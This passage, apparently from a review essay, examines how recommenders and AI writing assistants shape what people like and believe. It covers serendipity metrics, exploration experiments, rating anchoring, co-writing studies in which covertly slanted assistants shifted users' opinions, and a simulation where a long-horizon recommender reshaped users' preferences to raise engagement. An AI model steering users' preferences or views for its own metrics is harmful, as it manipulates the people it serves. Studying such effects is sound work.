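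A company that wants to score millions of recommendations can't survey every user, so it has to estimate relevance too. Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, tested four such formulas on the Taobao ratings and the MovieLens survey. The best one had correlations of 0.046 on Taobao and 0.057 on MovieLens. The weighted sum from the table did worst, at 0.009 and 0.0005.

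Kang and colleagues also had language models play the user and guess the rating from the last ten items. With five examples, GPT-4's guesses had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.12 on Taobao and 0.15 on MovieLens. Averaging several models and adding extra data, such as the user's curiosity score, raised the correlations to 0.20 and 0.215. These are about four times as high as the formulas' correlations, but a correlation of 0.215 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in people's ratings, and it was the best result from a search over many combinations.

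Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, had a language model sort MovieLens recommendations into serendipitous, neutral and not serendipitous. Its best accuracy was 47%, lower than the roughly 62% it would have scored by labeling every item not serendipitous. Tokutake and colleagues then used the model to compare six recommenders, and found that the four designed for serendipity didn't consistently beat the two ordinary ones. That finding may well be true, but the model's low accuracy makes the comparison weak evidence for it.

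Both studies used models that are now old. Current models may be better at guessing what would delight a person, but they would still be guessing from ten items and know nothing else about that person.

### What happens in live experiments

Companies can also change what real users see and measure how they respond. Most of this work is called exploration, which means showing people items whose appeal the system can't yet predict with confidence. This may help users find new interests, and it also helps the system identify which items are good.

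Ordinary experiments tend to make exploration look useless or harmful, because people click less on uncertain items and the benefits come later. Also, if half the users explore and find a good video, the system soon shows it to the other half, and the difference between the groups disappears. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem on a Google short-video platform with billions of users by splitting the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored their own 5% of the videos.

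One group had some slots reserved for new and little-seen videos. A video lost access to these slots once it had collected a set number of positive reactions. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached large audiences in this group than in the comparison group, whether "large" meant ten thousand positive reactions or ten million. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the share of videos hidden, and the drop grew over time.

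A third test changed the ranking itself. Normally the system ranks videos by its best estimate of how likely the user is to finish each one. In the test, it instead used an estimate drawn at random from the plausible range for each video, so a video it was unsure about sometimes ranked first. Over six weeks, users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied users, as judged by a model that predicts answers to a satisfaction survey, rose steadily.

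*PIE* (2023) describes a four-week test of exploration on Facebook Watch. Exploration increased strong connections between viewers and creators by 3.5%, and strong connections with creators new to the viewer by 0.85%. These percentages are small, as is usual on huge platforms, but the effects are in the same direction as Google's.

Alibaba's results at first look much larger. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that now runs on the Taobao home page. One language model condenses a shopper's long history into a short profile. A second, trained on examples graded by stronger models and human annotators, writes the title of a product that might surprise and please that shopper. The system looks for matching products, stores them for up to a day, and gives them extra weight when it ranks the page.

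In a two-week test against a version that already had some serendipity features, the share of serendipitous items on the page rose from 18.3% to 24.0%. Clicks on these items rose by 29.6% and purchases of them by 27.6%, while overall purchases fell by 0.7%. Xi and colleagues also withheld all serendipity features from a small group of shoppers for four months. Other shoppers clicked on serendipitous items about nine times as often as this group and bought about eleven times as many, and their total purchases were 1% higher.

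In these live tests, a serendipitous item only had to come from a category, brand or seller that the shopper hadn't seen in their last ten days of visits. A plain black T-shirt from an unfamiliar seller would qualify, even if the shopper had spent the week looking at black T-shirts. The ninefold rise is also partly due to the system displaying more of these items. To measure user experience, Xi and colleagues counted people who scrolled past more than 200 items. That number rose by 3%, but people may scroll that far because they are enjoying themselves or because they haven't found what they came for.

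In the newest work, a language model describes possible new interests in words. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) uses a small version of Google's Gemini to write two kinds of description for each user, one summarising their existing interests and one proposing interests to explore. The recommender then looks for items that match these descriptions. In a live experiment, this led more users to explore topics outside their usual range, and the paper attributes the gain mainly to the proposed interests. An AI assistant does much the same when it suggests pottery to someone who has never mentioned it.

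### A taste found or a taste made

Nearly all these numbers depend on a judgement of relevance that comes from a model or from the user after they have met the item. Suppose Mara's music service plays her throat singing several times over a month, and her relevance score for it goes from 0.6 to 0.8. The serendipity score rises by a third:

$$(1 - 0.3) \times 0.6 = 0.42 \quad\longrightarrow\quad (1 - 0.3) \times 0.8 = 0.56.$$

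As with the pottery class, she may have discovered a taste or acquired one. The two are hard to distinguish even in principle, and the score is 0.56 in either case. A system can raise this score by finding a better record or by continuing to play the same one.

The calculation holds her history fixed. If the service adds the throat singing to her history, similarity also rises. At a similarity of 0.5, the score would be $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, slightly lower than at the start, and the new taste would count as one of Mara's existing tastes. The metric would then favour recommending something else unfamiliar. Whether or not the service updates her history, the score doesn't record that her taste changed or why.

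One fix is to score the item by its relevance before the user first hears it and never update that score. Throat singing would stay at 0.42 however often the service played it, so the service would gain nothing by repeating it. But some of the best tastes develop slowly, and the service would get no credit for those. The score would also depend on guessing how someone will respond to music they have never heard, and such guesses are the least accurate.

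Delayed ratings work better if the service stops playing the music in the meantime. If Mara's relevance score has dropped back to 0.6 after three months without the music, the rise was probably just familiarity wearing off. If it is still 0.8, the liking has lasted, but the repetition may still have created it. To measure the effect of the repetition, the service would need a baseline, such as similar listeners to whom it played the album only once. Vente and colleagues mention a rarely used metric that also relies on a comparison, estimating how much longer a user would have taken to find the item unaided. It requires dated records of what people discover without the system, which hardly exist.

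Researchers can also ask users about their past interests. Binst and Smets list an older questionnaire, by Oku and Hattori, that asked readers whether a recommended book had interested them for the first time or whether they had already been interested in it. Such answers would distinguish the date-night bar from the foraging video as long as people remember their earlier interests accurately, but someone who now loves foraging may well feel that they always would have.

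It would help more to ask people beforehand what kinds of surprise they want. The flavors that Binst and Smets describe would be reasonable options to offer, although they designed their questionnaire for use afterward. Mara could ask for hidden gems within choral music and things that solve a problem she has, and decline new hobbies. Her answer would reflect what she wanted before any suggestion could influence her. The Taobao study gives some reason to ask rather than infer. When Chen and colleagues measured curiosity with the test, the correlation with felt serendipity stayed around 0.7, but when they estimated curiosity from the variety of products a person had clicked on, it dropped to between 0.54 and 0.57.

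Users can only accept or refuse kinds of surprise in advance, because asking them to approve a particular surprise would spoil it. Refusals work well, since an assistant that suggests pottery to someone who declined new hobbies has plainly overstepped. Once a user has agreed, however, the answer restrains the assistant much less. If Mara ticks "new interests", almost anything the assistant could get her to like would count.

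## How a change of preference differs from learning, discovery and anchoring

Mara used to sing on Thursday evenings, and now she makes pottery. Her preferences may have changed, but people choose differently after a suggestion for several reasons, most of which don't involve a change in what they value. Telling Mara about a pottery class is quite different from changing her so that she wants one, even though she makes the same booking in both cases.

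### Five ways to end up at the potter's wheel

Mara may simply have learned new facts. She hadn't known that a studio ten minutes away ran a class for beginners, or that it cost less than a night at the cinema. Once she knew, pottery was the better choice by standards she had held for years.

She may have discovered a taste she already had. This is also a kind of learning, but she learned how she reacts to clay, which she could not have found out from any description of the class.

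Anchoring pulls a person's answer toward a number they have just seen. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a given percentage, then asked for their own estimate. People given a lower percentage guessed lower. If the assistant's card had predicted that Mara would give the class 4.8 stars and she later gave it five, the card might have raised her rating without changing her opinion of the class.

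Habit and convenience can also change what a user does without changing her opinion. The assistant books the class, pays for it and puts it in her calendar, while to go to choir she would have to write to the secretary about next term. She goes to the class at first because it is easier, and after ten weeks she goes every Thursday out of habit.

Or Mara may really value different things now. The cleanest way to define this is to rule out the other explanations. If she had only the facts she had before, saw no numbers, and could attend choir and pottery equally easily, she might still rank them differently than she used to. If so, and if her liking for pottery wasn't there all along, her values have changed.

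One of these processes can lead to another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that behaviour often comes before the preference it seems to express, and that people on average prefer activities they find easy. By spring, Mara can throw a decent bowl. She may have started going because the assistant made it easy to go, and come to care about pottery because she got good at it.

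### Three tests

One test is to stop the suggestions and wait. Another is to offer the person something new that the suggestions never mentioned. A third is to tell them what influenced them. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Does it last? | Does it carry over to new items? | Does it survive being told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Yes, while she remembers them and they stay true | Only where the same facts matter | Yes, if the facts are true |
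| A taste already held | Yes | Yes, to similar things | Yes |
| Anchoring | Probably not for long | No | It should shrink, if she can correct for it |
| Habit or convenience | Until something else becomes as easy | No | Yes, since knowing about it doesn't reduce the effort |
| Changed values | Yes | Yes, to similar things | Usually |

Experimenters can make these tests more precise by changing one thing at a time. To test whether new facts explain the change, they can give people the same facts in a plain list and see whether their choices shift as much. To test for anchoring, they can vary only the number. To test for convenience, they can make the alternative equally easy to choose.

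A discovered taste and a change in values still have nearly the same answers in every column. Telling them apart requires evidence from before the first suggestion, such as an old message in which Mara says she misses working with her hands. The speed of the change helps a little, since a taste she already had will usually show in the first session or two, while one created by repetition should grow as the assistant repeats the suggestion.

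Telling people where a judgement came from can also test two different things. One is whether the judgement then moves back, and the other is whether they would still stand by it. Someone can sincerely disown an influence and remain under it, and someone who doesn't believe they were influenced will never consider whether they mind.

### When there was nothing there to change

This assumes that Mara had a preference about pottery before the assistant brought it up, and she may not have had one. Economists often treat a choice as revealing an existing ranking. Franklin and colleagues collect reasons to doubt this. People's answers vary with the wording of the question. They judge an object differently by itself than next to an alternative. How they settle an unfamiliar dilemma depends on their surroundings and on how somebody presents it. According to the view that preferences are constructed,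 people often have no stored ranking and work out a preference when they need one, from whatever is on their minds at the time.

If that is right, the pottery suggestion changed no preference, and it is unclear what anchoring distorts, because Mara has no true rating that the number could shift her answer away from.

A constructed preference still has limits, and is better pictured as a range than as a point. Suppose Mara has just tried a class and could sincerely give it anything from 3.2 to 3.9 stars, depending on her mood and how someone asks. If she sees a predicted rating of 4.5, she works down until she reaches a number that feels right, which is 3.9. If she sees 2.5, she works up to 3.2. Changing the prediction by two stars changes her answer by 0.7. Neither answer is false, and no prediction would lead her to sincerely give one star. A real change of preference moves the range, so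 that ratings she would once have found absurd now feel right. Experimenters can look for such a change by asking in several different ways.

### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

In 2003, *Is seeing believing?*, by Cosley, Lam and colleagues, reported three experiments on whether the predicted ratings a recommender system displays affect what people think of the items. The researchers' questions included whether a system could make someone rate a bad film as good, and whether users would notice altered predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, said at the time that as far as they knew nobody had studied the question, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. Participants rated films they had already seen, and their ratings moved toward the predictions.

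In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) had people watch television programmes in a laboratory and rate them straight afterwards. The ratings moved toward the predicted rating shown on the screen. Hazy memory might explain such a shift when people rate a film they saw last year, but collecting ratings straight after the viewing removed most of that haziness.

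In 2022 the same researchers, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reviewed the experiments since then in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. They put the effect at about 0.35 stars for every star by which the experimenters raised or lowered the prediction, on a scale of one to five. They found it for films, television, songs and jokes. It appeared both when the experimenters made up the prediction and when they altered a working recommender's prediction.

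In a 2018 experiment, the same team sold songs to participants. They saw a predicted star rating, had to listen to a sample, and named the price they would pay, between 0 and 99 cents. An extra star raised the price by almost 20%, so someone who would have paid 50 cents paid nearly 60. Carelessness is a poor explanation for this effect, because participants were spending money rather than just giving ratings. The result also counts against the theory that people merely copy a number from one scale onto an identical one, because the predictions were in stars and the prices were in cents.

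The experiment doesn't establish that the extra star made people like the songs more. A buyer expects to play a song many times, and someone who trusts the recommender could reasonably take a high prediction as evidence that the song will grow on them. That would be learning from false information. This explanation fits the prices rather well but the jokes less well, because people don't need a prediction to know how funny they found a joke ten seconds ago.

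Other results in the review favour anchoring more clearly. When people saw a list of items described as the best picks for them, without predicted ratings, their own ratings showed no detectable bias. The bias came back when the list included the predictions, so it seems to have depended on seeing a number. Showing an average of other users' ratings biased people about as much as showing a personal prediction, and showing both had no more effect than showing one. Two numbers would probably have moved people further if they were treating them as separate evidence. The team also tried seven ways of displaying predictions. Pictures biased people less than numerals, but none of the designs removed the effect.

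These experiments support anchoring, along with some mistaken learning. They can't support discovery, because the experimenters chose at random whose predictions to raise, and a hidden taste for a song doesn't depend on that choice. They don't settle whether people's values changed, because hardly anyone has checked again later. Adomavicius and colleagues list a day, three days, a week and a month as delays that researchers still need to test.

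According to the same review, this effect matters even if it fades within the hour, because recommenders learn from ratings. Their designers assume that a rating given after watching reflects only the experience of watching. Adomavicius and colleagues call the failure of this assumption "preference pollution". Suppose Mara would give an album 3.5 stars if she saw no prediction, but the system predicts 4.5. If her rating rises by 0.35 stars for each star the prediction is too high, she reports 3.85. The system's recorded error is then 0.65 stars, about a third less than its true error of one star. Her inflated rating is also used to predict what similar listeners will like. A seller who can raise the displayed prediction also gets higher ratings, which the system will treat as confirmation that the prediction was right.

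The finding about lists is mildly reassuring for proactive assistants. A morning card about a pottery class has no star rating, so this effect may not arise. But the card might include a percentage match, as Netflix does, or a phrase like "you'll love this", and the review does not establish whether words have the same effect as numbers.

### Completions that nobody asked for

People rate an item after experiencing it, whereas a writing assistant offers completions while they are still working out what to say. These completions are also unrequested. They appear as grey text whenever the writer pauses, and pressing Tab accepts them.

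Early work looked at style. Arnold and colleagues found in 2020 that people who typed with suggestions wrote shorter and more predictable text, according to *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022). The finding about length has not held for newer tools that offer whole phrases. Lehmann and colleagues' own 18 participants wrote more with AI than without. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023), 738 people wrote to a manager asking for a promotion, and those with an assistant averaged 160 words, against 96 for those without. The finding about predictability has more support from later work. In the essays that *Reactive Writers* analyses, people with an assistant covered a narrower set of topics than people who wrote alone.

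Convenience can explain all of this, because people can accept a stock phrase without changing their minds. The more interesting question is whether they come to believe what they have accepted.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others wrote with an assistant built on GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 35% of the unaided writers said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had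 used the favourable assistant.

Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) raises this worry about such studies in general, since crowdworkers have less reason than ordinary users to make sure a suggestion says what they mean. Jakesch and colleagues checked for this and found that their participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The assistant had the most effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds, shifting their posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it still shifted the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. So convenience accounts for part of the effect on the writing. It doesn't obviously account for any of the effect on survey answers, since agreeing with the assistant there saved no effort.

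New facts could still explain the change, because the assistant showed people arguments that the unaided writers never saw. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, because persuasion by argument should build up over the course of a post, but the assistant's slant showed from the first sentence. This is some evidence for their view, though one good argument at the start could have had the same result.

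### The follow-up experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers tested the explanation directly in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests, some had none, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. The assistant shifted people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with unaided writers, and by more than the list did. Facts and arguments therefore explain at most some of the shift, and something about writing with the assistant adds to it.

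The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggested words. Williams-Ceci takes this to mean that seeing the suggestions may be enough to cause it. That is possible, but users chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have held different opinions from the rest to begin with.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people only after the writing task what they used to think, and the assistant had slightly influenced even those memories. In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci's team addressed this problem by recording the views of 1,097 people weeks in advance, on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. After people wrote with a slanted assistant, their views had moved toward the assistant's, while the views of people who wrote without one had not changed.

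This is good evidence that the assistant changed what people reported believing, on several topics and with two models. It is weaker evidence that the change lasts. The first measurement came weeks before the writing and the last came right after it, so nobody knows what these people thought a month later.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible mechanisms, which differ in how deep the change goes. People may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had just written, because the mismatch was uncomfortable. They may have had no firm opinion and inferred one from their own text, which is close to constructing a preference on the spot. Or the assistant's arguments may just have been uppermost in their minds, so the effect would probably wear off as other thoughts returned. The experiments don't distinguish between these mechanisms.

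### How the suggestions get in

*Reactive Writers* gives the most detailed account of what happens between a writer pausing and pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. The researchers, including Jakesch, replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because the reanalysis uses the same data, it explains the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it.

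Writers usually start by searching their memories. In these sessions, a suggested sentence appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer had remembered anything useful. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the sentence instead of working out what they thought. As one put it, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They went on to adapt the sentence to their own voice and add examples from their own lives, but the point they were making came from the suggestion.

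The timings fit this account. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session.

The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were almost four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it, and 1.65 times as high counting only the words that people typed themselves. Part of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues what the writer has begun, and a person already writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But the researchers assigned the favourable and critical assistants at random, and the two groups' essays drifted toward different topics, which reverse causation can't explain.

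Suggestions could influence even people who rejected them. One participant disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and argued against it point by point, so the suggestions still determined which points the participant addressed. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits but ended up writing about fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". These people already knew that social media has good and bad sides. The assistant affected which side they had in mind when asked for their opinion, which didn't require them to value anything new.

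### Whether it helps to tell people

Most people in these experiments didn't notice the slant. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's slant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people whose views conflicted with it. Only about a fifth of the second group believed the assistant had influenced their argument.

Telling people about the assistant's bias, the obvious remedy, did not work. In the second of Williams-Ceci's experiments, some participants read a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it straight afterwards. Dolan reports that neither group's views shifted any less. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports a similar result for chatbots. People discussed politics with a model that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. Those who recognised the bias were affected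 as much as those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were affected slightly less.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by contrast, reports that such warnings reduce how much of an AI's bias people take on. The tasks may explain the difference. People who are told that an AI makes mistakes can look for them, but the writing assistants mostly offered sentences that were true or at least defensible. The bias lay in which sentences they offered, and checking each sentence doesn't reveal it because the omitted ones never appear on the screen.

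Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested a milder measure than a warning: a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance it gives to family, work and religion. The 149 participants, from India and the United States, wrote with the AI's help about topics such as a favourite food or holiday. Without the chart, 36% of the average essay came from the AI, compared with 24% for people who saw the chart at the outset. Essays on a given topic also resembled one another less in the group that saw the chart. Two other groups first answered questions about their own values, and one of these saw the AI's values next to their own. Their reliance also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. The paper's headline figure of a 20% reduction is an average across all three groups.

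The one clear result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis seems to count each person's two essays as independent observations. The result is also about reliance on suggestions, not changes in opinion. If people who accept no suggested words can still shift their views, then getting people to accept fewer words may leave much of the influence in place. The chart seems to work reasonably well against reliance that comes from convenience, but nobody has shown that it reduces other kinds of influence.

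### From opinions back to pottery

An opinion about fracking is not a taste for clay. People can support an opinion with reasons and give it up when the reasons fail, whereas a liking for pottery comes mostly from doing pottery. A few grey sentences might therefore move a taste less than an opinion. They might also move it more, since someone who has never touched clay has nothing to check the suggestion against. The experiments on songs and television do measure tastes, but they use displayed numbers and stop at the end of the session. Neither body of work follows people for months, which is how long Mara's story takes. (What recommenders do to people's tastes over longer periods is a matter for field studies and simulations.)

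Tests of carry-over are rare too, though a good design exists. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed. Their first answers also became more biased as the trials went on. Because people gave these answers before seeing the AI's judgement of that set of faces, the influence must have carried over from earlier trials. Researchers could test a music service in the same way, by asking listeners to rate unfamiliar albums before it recommends anything.

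Mara can take all three tests. For the first, the assistant would have to stop mentioning and booking pottery at the end of term, because until then she has paid for the class and people there expect her. If she signs up again by herself, convenience wasn't keeping her in the class, although habit might be. If she lets it lapse and hardly notices, she was probably going because it was convenient.

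To check for carry-over, we would look at what she does outside the Thursday class. If she now turns over mugs in shops to look at the glaze, or would take a class at another studio with strangers, that would suggest a taste for pottery, whether discovered or created. If she only wants this class, she may mainly like the company. The choir needs the same check. She still plays her Requiem on Sundays, and if she would go back to singing as soon as rehearsals moved to Tuesdays, then her love of singing hasn't faded and she was only choosing between two activities for one free evening.

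Then somebody tells her that the assistant may have picked pottery because people with a weekly class are easier to predict. She will very likely say that she loves it anyway. Her answer counts against anchoring and against a false belief that she would now want to correct, but it can't show how much the assistant influenced her. The people who wrote about fracking also felt that their opinions were their own, and a warning made no difference to how far those opinions moved.

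If Mara passes all three tests, new facts can explain why she first went, but not the glazes. Those reflect either a taste she already had or a change in what she values. Her memory is an unreliable guide to which, as it was for the writers whose memories of their earlier views shifted when their views did. Unless an old message shows which it was, the best evidence would come from people much like her whose assistants never mentioned pottery.

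## How to measure the shift that a system causes

Mara's tastes would have changed somewhat over the year without any assistant. She might have tired of the choir, or a colleague might have taken her to a pottery fair. An induced shift is the part of a change in preference that would not have happened without the system. To measure it, we have to compare her actual preferences with a baseline, the course they would have taken without the assistant. Nobody can observe this baseline, because Mara lived through only one version of the year. Researchers have to choose a stand-in, and the size of the measured shift depends a good deal on which one they choose.

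### Three possible baselines

Suppose Mara's liking for pottery was 2 out of 10 before the first suggestion and is 8 a year later. Among people like her who had no assistant, it rose from 2 to 3 over the same year, because ceramics were in fashion. Among people like her whose assistants suggested evening classes at random, it rose to 4. The induced shift is 6 points compared with her own starting level, 5 compared with the people who had no assistant, and 4 compared with the people who got random suggestions.

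The first figure uses Mara's initial preferences as the baseline. This is the easiest method because it needs no comparison group, but it attributes every change in her preferences that year to the assistant, including any caused by the fashion for ceramics. If she had used a paper calendar instead, the same method would have attributed a one-point shift to the calendar. The method can also miss real influence. If Mara was about to lose interest in singing and the assistant kept her interested by playing her choral records, her preferences would end where they began and the measured shift would be zero. Also, "initial" usually means the day of the first measurement, when other recommenders may already have been influencing her for years.

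The second figure compares her with people who live without the system. This fits the definition of an induced shift best, but it requires deciding what "without" means. If Mara would otherwise have used a rival assistant that also promotes pottery, the shift is close to zero, and both companies could truthfully claim that their own product causes almost no shift. If "without" means no suggestions from anyone, the comparison also includes the effect of plain information. A card on a noticeboard might have led her to the same class, but her liking for pottery would still count as induced by the system.

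The third figure compares the assistant with one that suggests things at random. Both groups get suggestions, so the difference reflects how the assistant picks them. But random suggestions influence people too. If a third of the local classes are pottery classes, a random assistant will often suggest pottery, and subtracting its effect will hide part of the shift. This baseline can also make a good recommender look suspicious, since a service that quickly finds the music someone would love will shift what they want further than a random one does. For an assistant that can suggest anything it can put into words, it is also unclear what "at random" would mean.

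### Estimating a shift before it happens

Before switching on a new recommender, a company would ideally know how it will change people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this from records of how people used earlier recommenders.

A list of numbers, $u_t$, represents a person's preferences at time $t$, and another list, $x$, represents an item. The value of the item to that person is $u_t^\top x$, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the first entry stands for choral music and the second for pottery, and Mara starts at $(0.9, 0.2)$. A concert, $(1, 0)$, is worth 0.9 to her, and a pottery class, $(0, 1)$, is worth 0.2. In practice, the lists would have many more entries, all unlabeled.

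The records contain only what people saw and what they chose, so Carroll and colleagues infer preferences by assuming a rule that links them to choices. If the items are equally common on the page, a person picks item $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If Mara picks pottery videos over choral ones four times out of five, the rule implies that pottery is worth 1.39 more to her when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.69 more when $\beta$ is 2. The clicks alone can't show which value of $\beta$ is right. In the paper's tests, the estimates of preferences stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong. But under this rule, bookings that Mara makes only because they are easy would look like a stronger taste for pottery.

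The researchers next train a neural network on the records. The network takes what a person has seen and chosen so far and estimates their current preferences. Combined with the choice rule, this estimate must predict the person's next choice. To test a new policy, the researchers let it pick a page of items, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add that choice to the history and repeat. Many such runs produce a forecast of how preferences would shift under a policy that nobody has used yet.

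The old recommender has already influenced existing users, so the paper includes a second version of the method for them. It estimates what they liked at the start from what they chose later, then simulates their whole history under a new policy. Both versions are least reliable when the new policy behaves very differently from anything in the records.

Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts", meaning changes in preferences that they more or less trust, and flag any policy that takes people far from these shifts. They don't try to define which shifts are good. One safe shift is no change from the initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would happen with a random recommender. They would rather use the preferences a person would develop with access to everything and full control over how their tastes evolved, but no such person exists to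 collect data from. They accept that their list is incomplete and that the method will sometimes flag harmless policies.

The distance between the actual shift and a safe one is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the person chose under the policy, $u_t$ is what they prefer by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would prefer at that point after a safe shift. In words, it is how much more people value what they chose than they would have valued it with the safe preferences.

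Suppose Mara's preferences end up at $(0.3, 0.8)$, while a random recommender would have moved them to $(0.8, 0.4)$. Each pottery class she chooses is now worth 0.8 to her. It would have been worth 0.2 under her initial preferences and 0.4 after the natural shift, so each class adds 0.6 to the distance from her initial preferences and 0.4 to the distance from the naturally shifted ones.

A weakness of this formula is that it considers only the items people choose. Mara's liking for choral music has dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, but that adds nothing to the distance if the policy no longer shows her concerts. If she goes to one concert for every class, each concert adds $0.3 - 0.9 = -0.6$ when measured against her initial preferences. This exactly cancels the class, so the total distance is zero even though her tastes have nearly swapped. The ordinary geometric distance between the two lists would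 be 0.85. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could replace theirs, and a different measure would probably be better for cases like Mara's.

### What happened to the simulated users

To check such estimates, researchers need to know people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. These users gradually shift toward tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy, without moving too far from what they currently like. Their preferences are points on a circle and start near 130 degrees. Users choose more consistently in two regions of the circle, around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

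The researchers compared a short-sighted policy, which accounts for only the next choice, with a long-horizon one. They also trained a long-horizon policy with a penalty, so that it had to score well under the initial and natural preferences as well as the current ones. The table shows the average value of users' choices over a run, measured by each set of preferences.

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
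|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one when measured by the sum, and the short-sighted one scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The long-horizon policy got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone to the same part of the circle. Users ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. With a random recommender, they would have drifted the other way.

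The penalised policy predictably scored best, because its training rewarded the same sum that the researchers used to score it. The comparison between the other two policies is more informative, since neither was trained on that sum. The paper describes the loss from the penalty as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that a company would notice.

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. When Carroll and colleagues used only their trained network, they estimated the unpenalised long-horizon policy's score at 8.91 instead of 6.33, and the penalised one's at 14.87 instead of 16.05. The estimates still ranked the two policies correctly, but considerably overstated the worse one's score.

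No real people took part in the study. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which a long-horizon system would benefit from changing what its users wanted, and their method detected the change. This is a reasonable first test of the method, but it provides no evidence about how much any real recommender changes what people want.

### Choices and tastes on Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) applies many of the same ideas to real viewers. Its model condenses a Netflix user's viewing history into a list of current tastes. The choice rule is from the same family as Carroll's, but adds a bonus for titles that the homepage recommends, so a title's value is its match with the viewer's tastes, plus any bonus, plus noise. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million Americans, who had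 roughly 7,000 titles to choose from.

The researchers then tested the model in a five-week experiment. Eight groups of about a million users each saw homepages that gave more room to one category, such as films instead of series, and less to other titles. The researchers measured where people's viewing went when a title became less prominent. The model's predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.86.

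According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they will watch it on a given day. But Netflix targets its recommendations, which explains most of the gap in viewing between people who get a recommendation and the average person who doesn't. About 51% of the gap exists because the people Netflix picks were already more likely to watch, and 42% because they respond more strongly to the recommendation. The effect that a recommendation would have on anybody accounts for only 7%. The model also predicts that a random recommender would reduce engagement by 16%, which suggests that people given the random baseline would simply watch less.

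None of this requires a change in taste. Someone who watches a dating show only because it fills the top row has made a different choice with the same preferences. The model's bonus captures this well because the bonus disappears when the title leaves the page.

However, the model infers tastes from viewing history. If the homepage gets someone to watch three dating shows, the model may assign them a stronger taste for dating shows the following week. The shows may have created that taste or merely revealed it. Zielnicki and colleagues say that they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two possibilities. Their approach is adequate for predicting what people will watch, but estimating the shift that the homepage causes requires separating the two. Netflix could get some evidence from the same experiment by giving everyone the ordinary homepage again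 afterwards and checking whether the groups still watched different things.

### A reminder to go to bed

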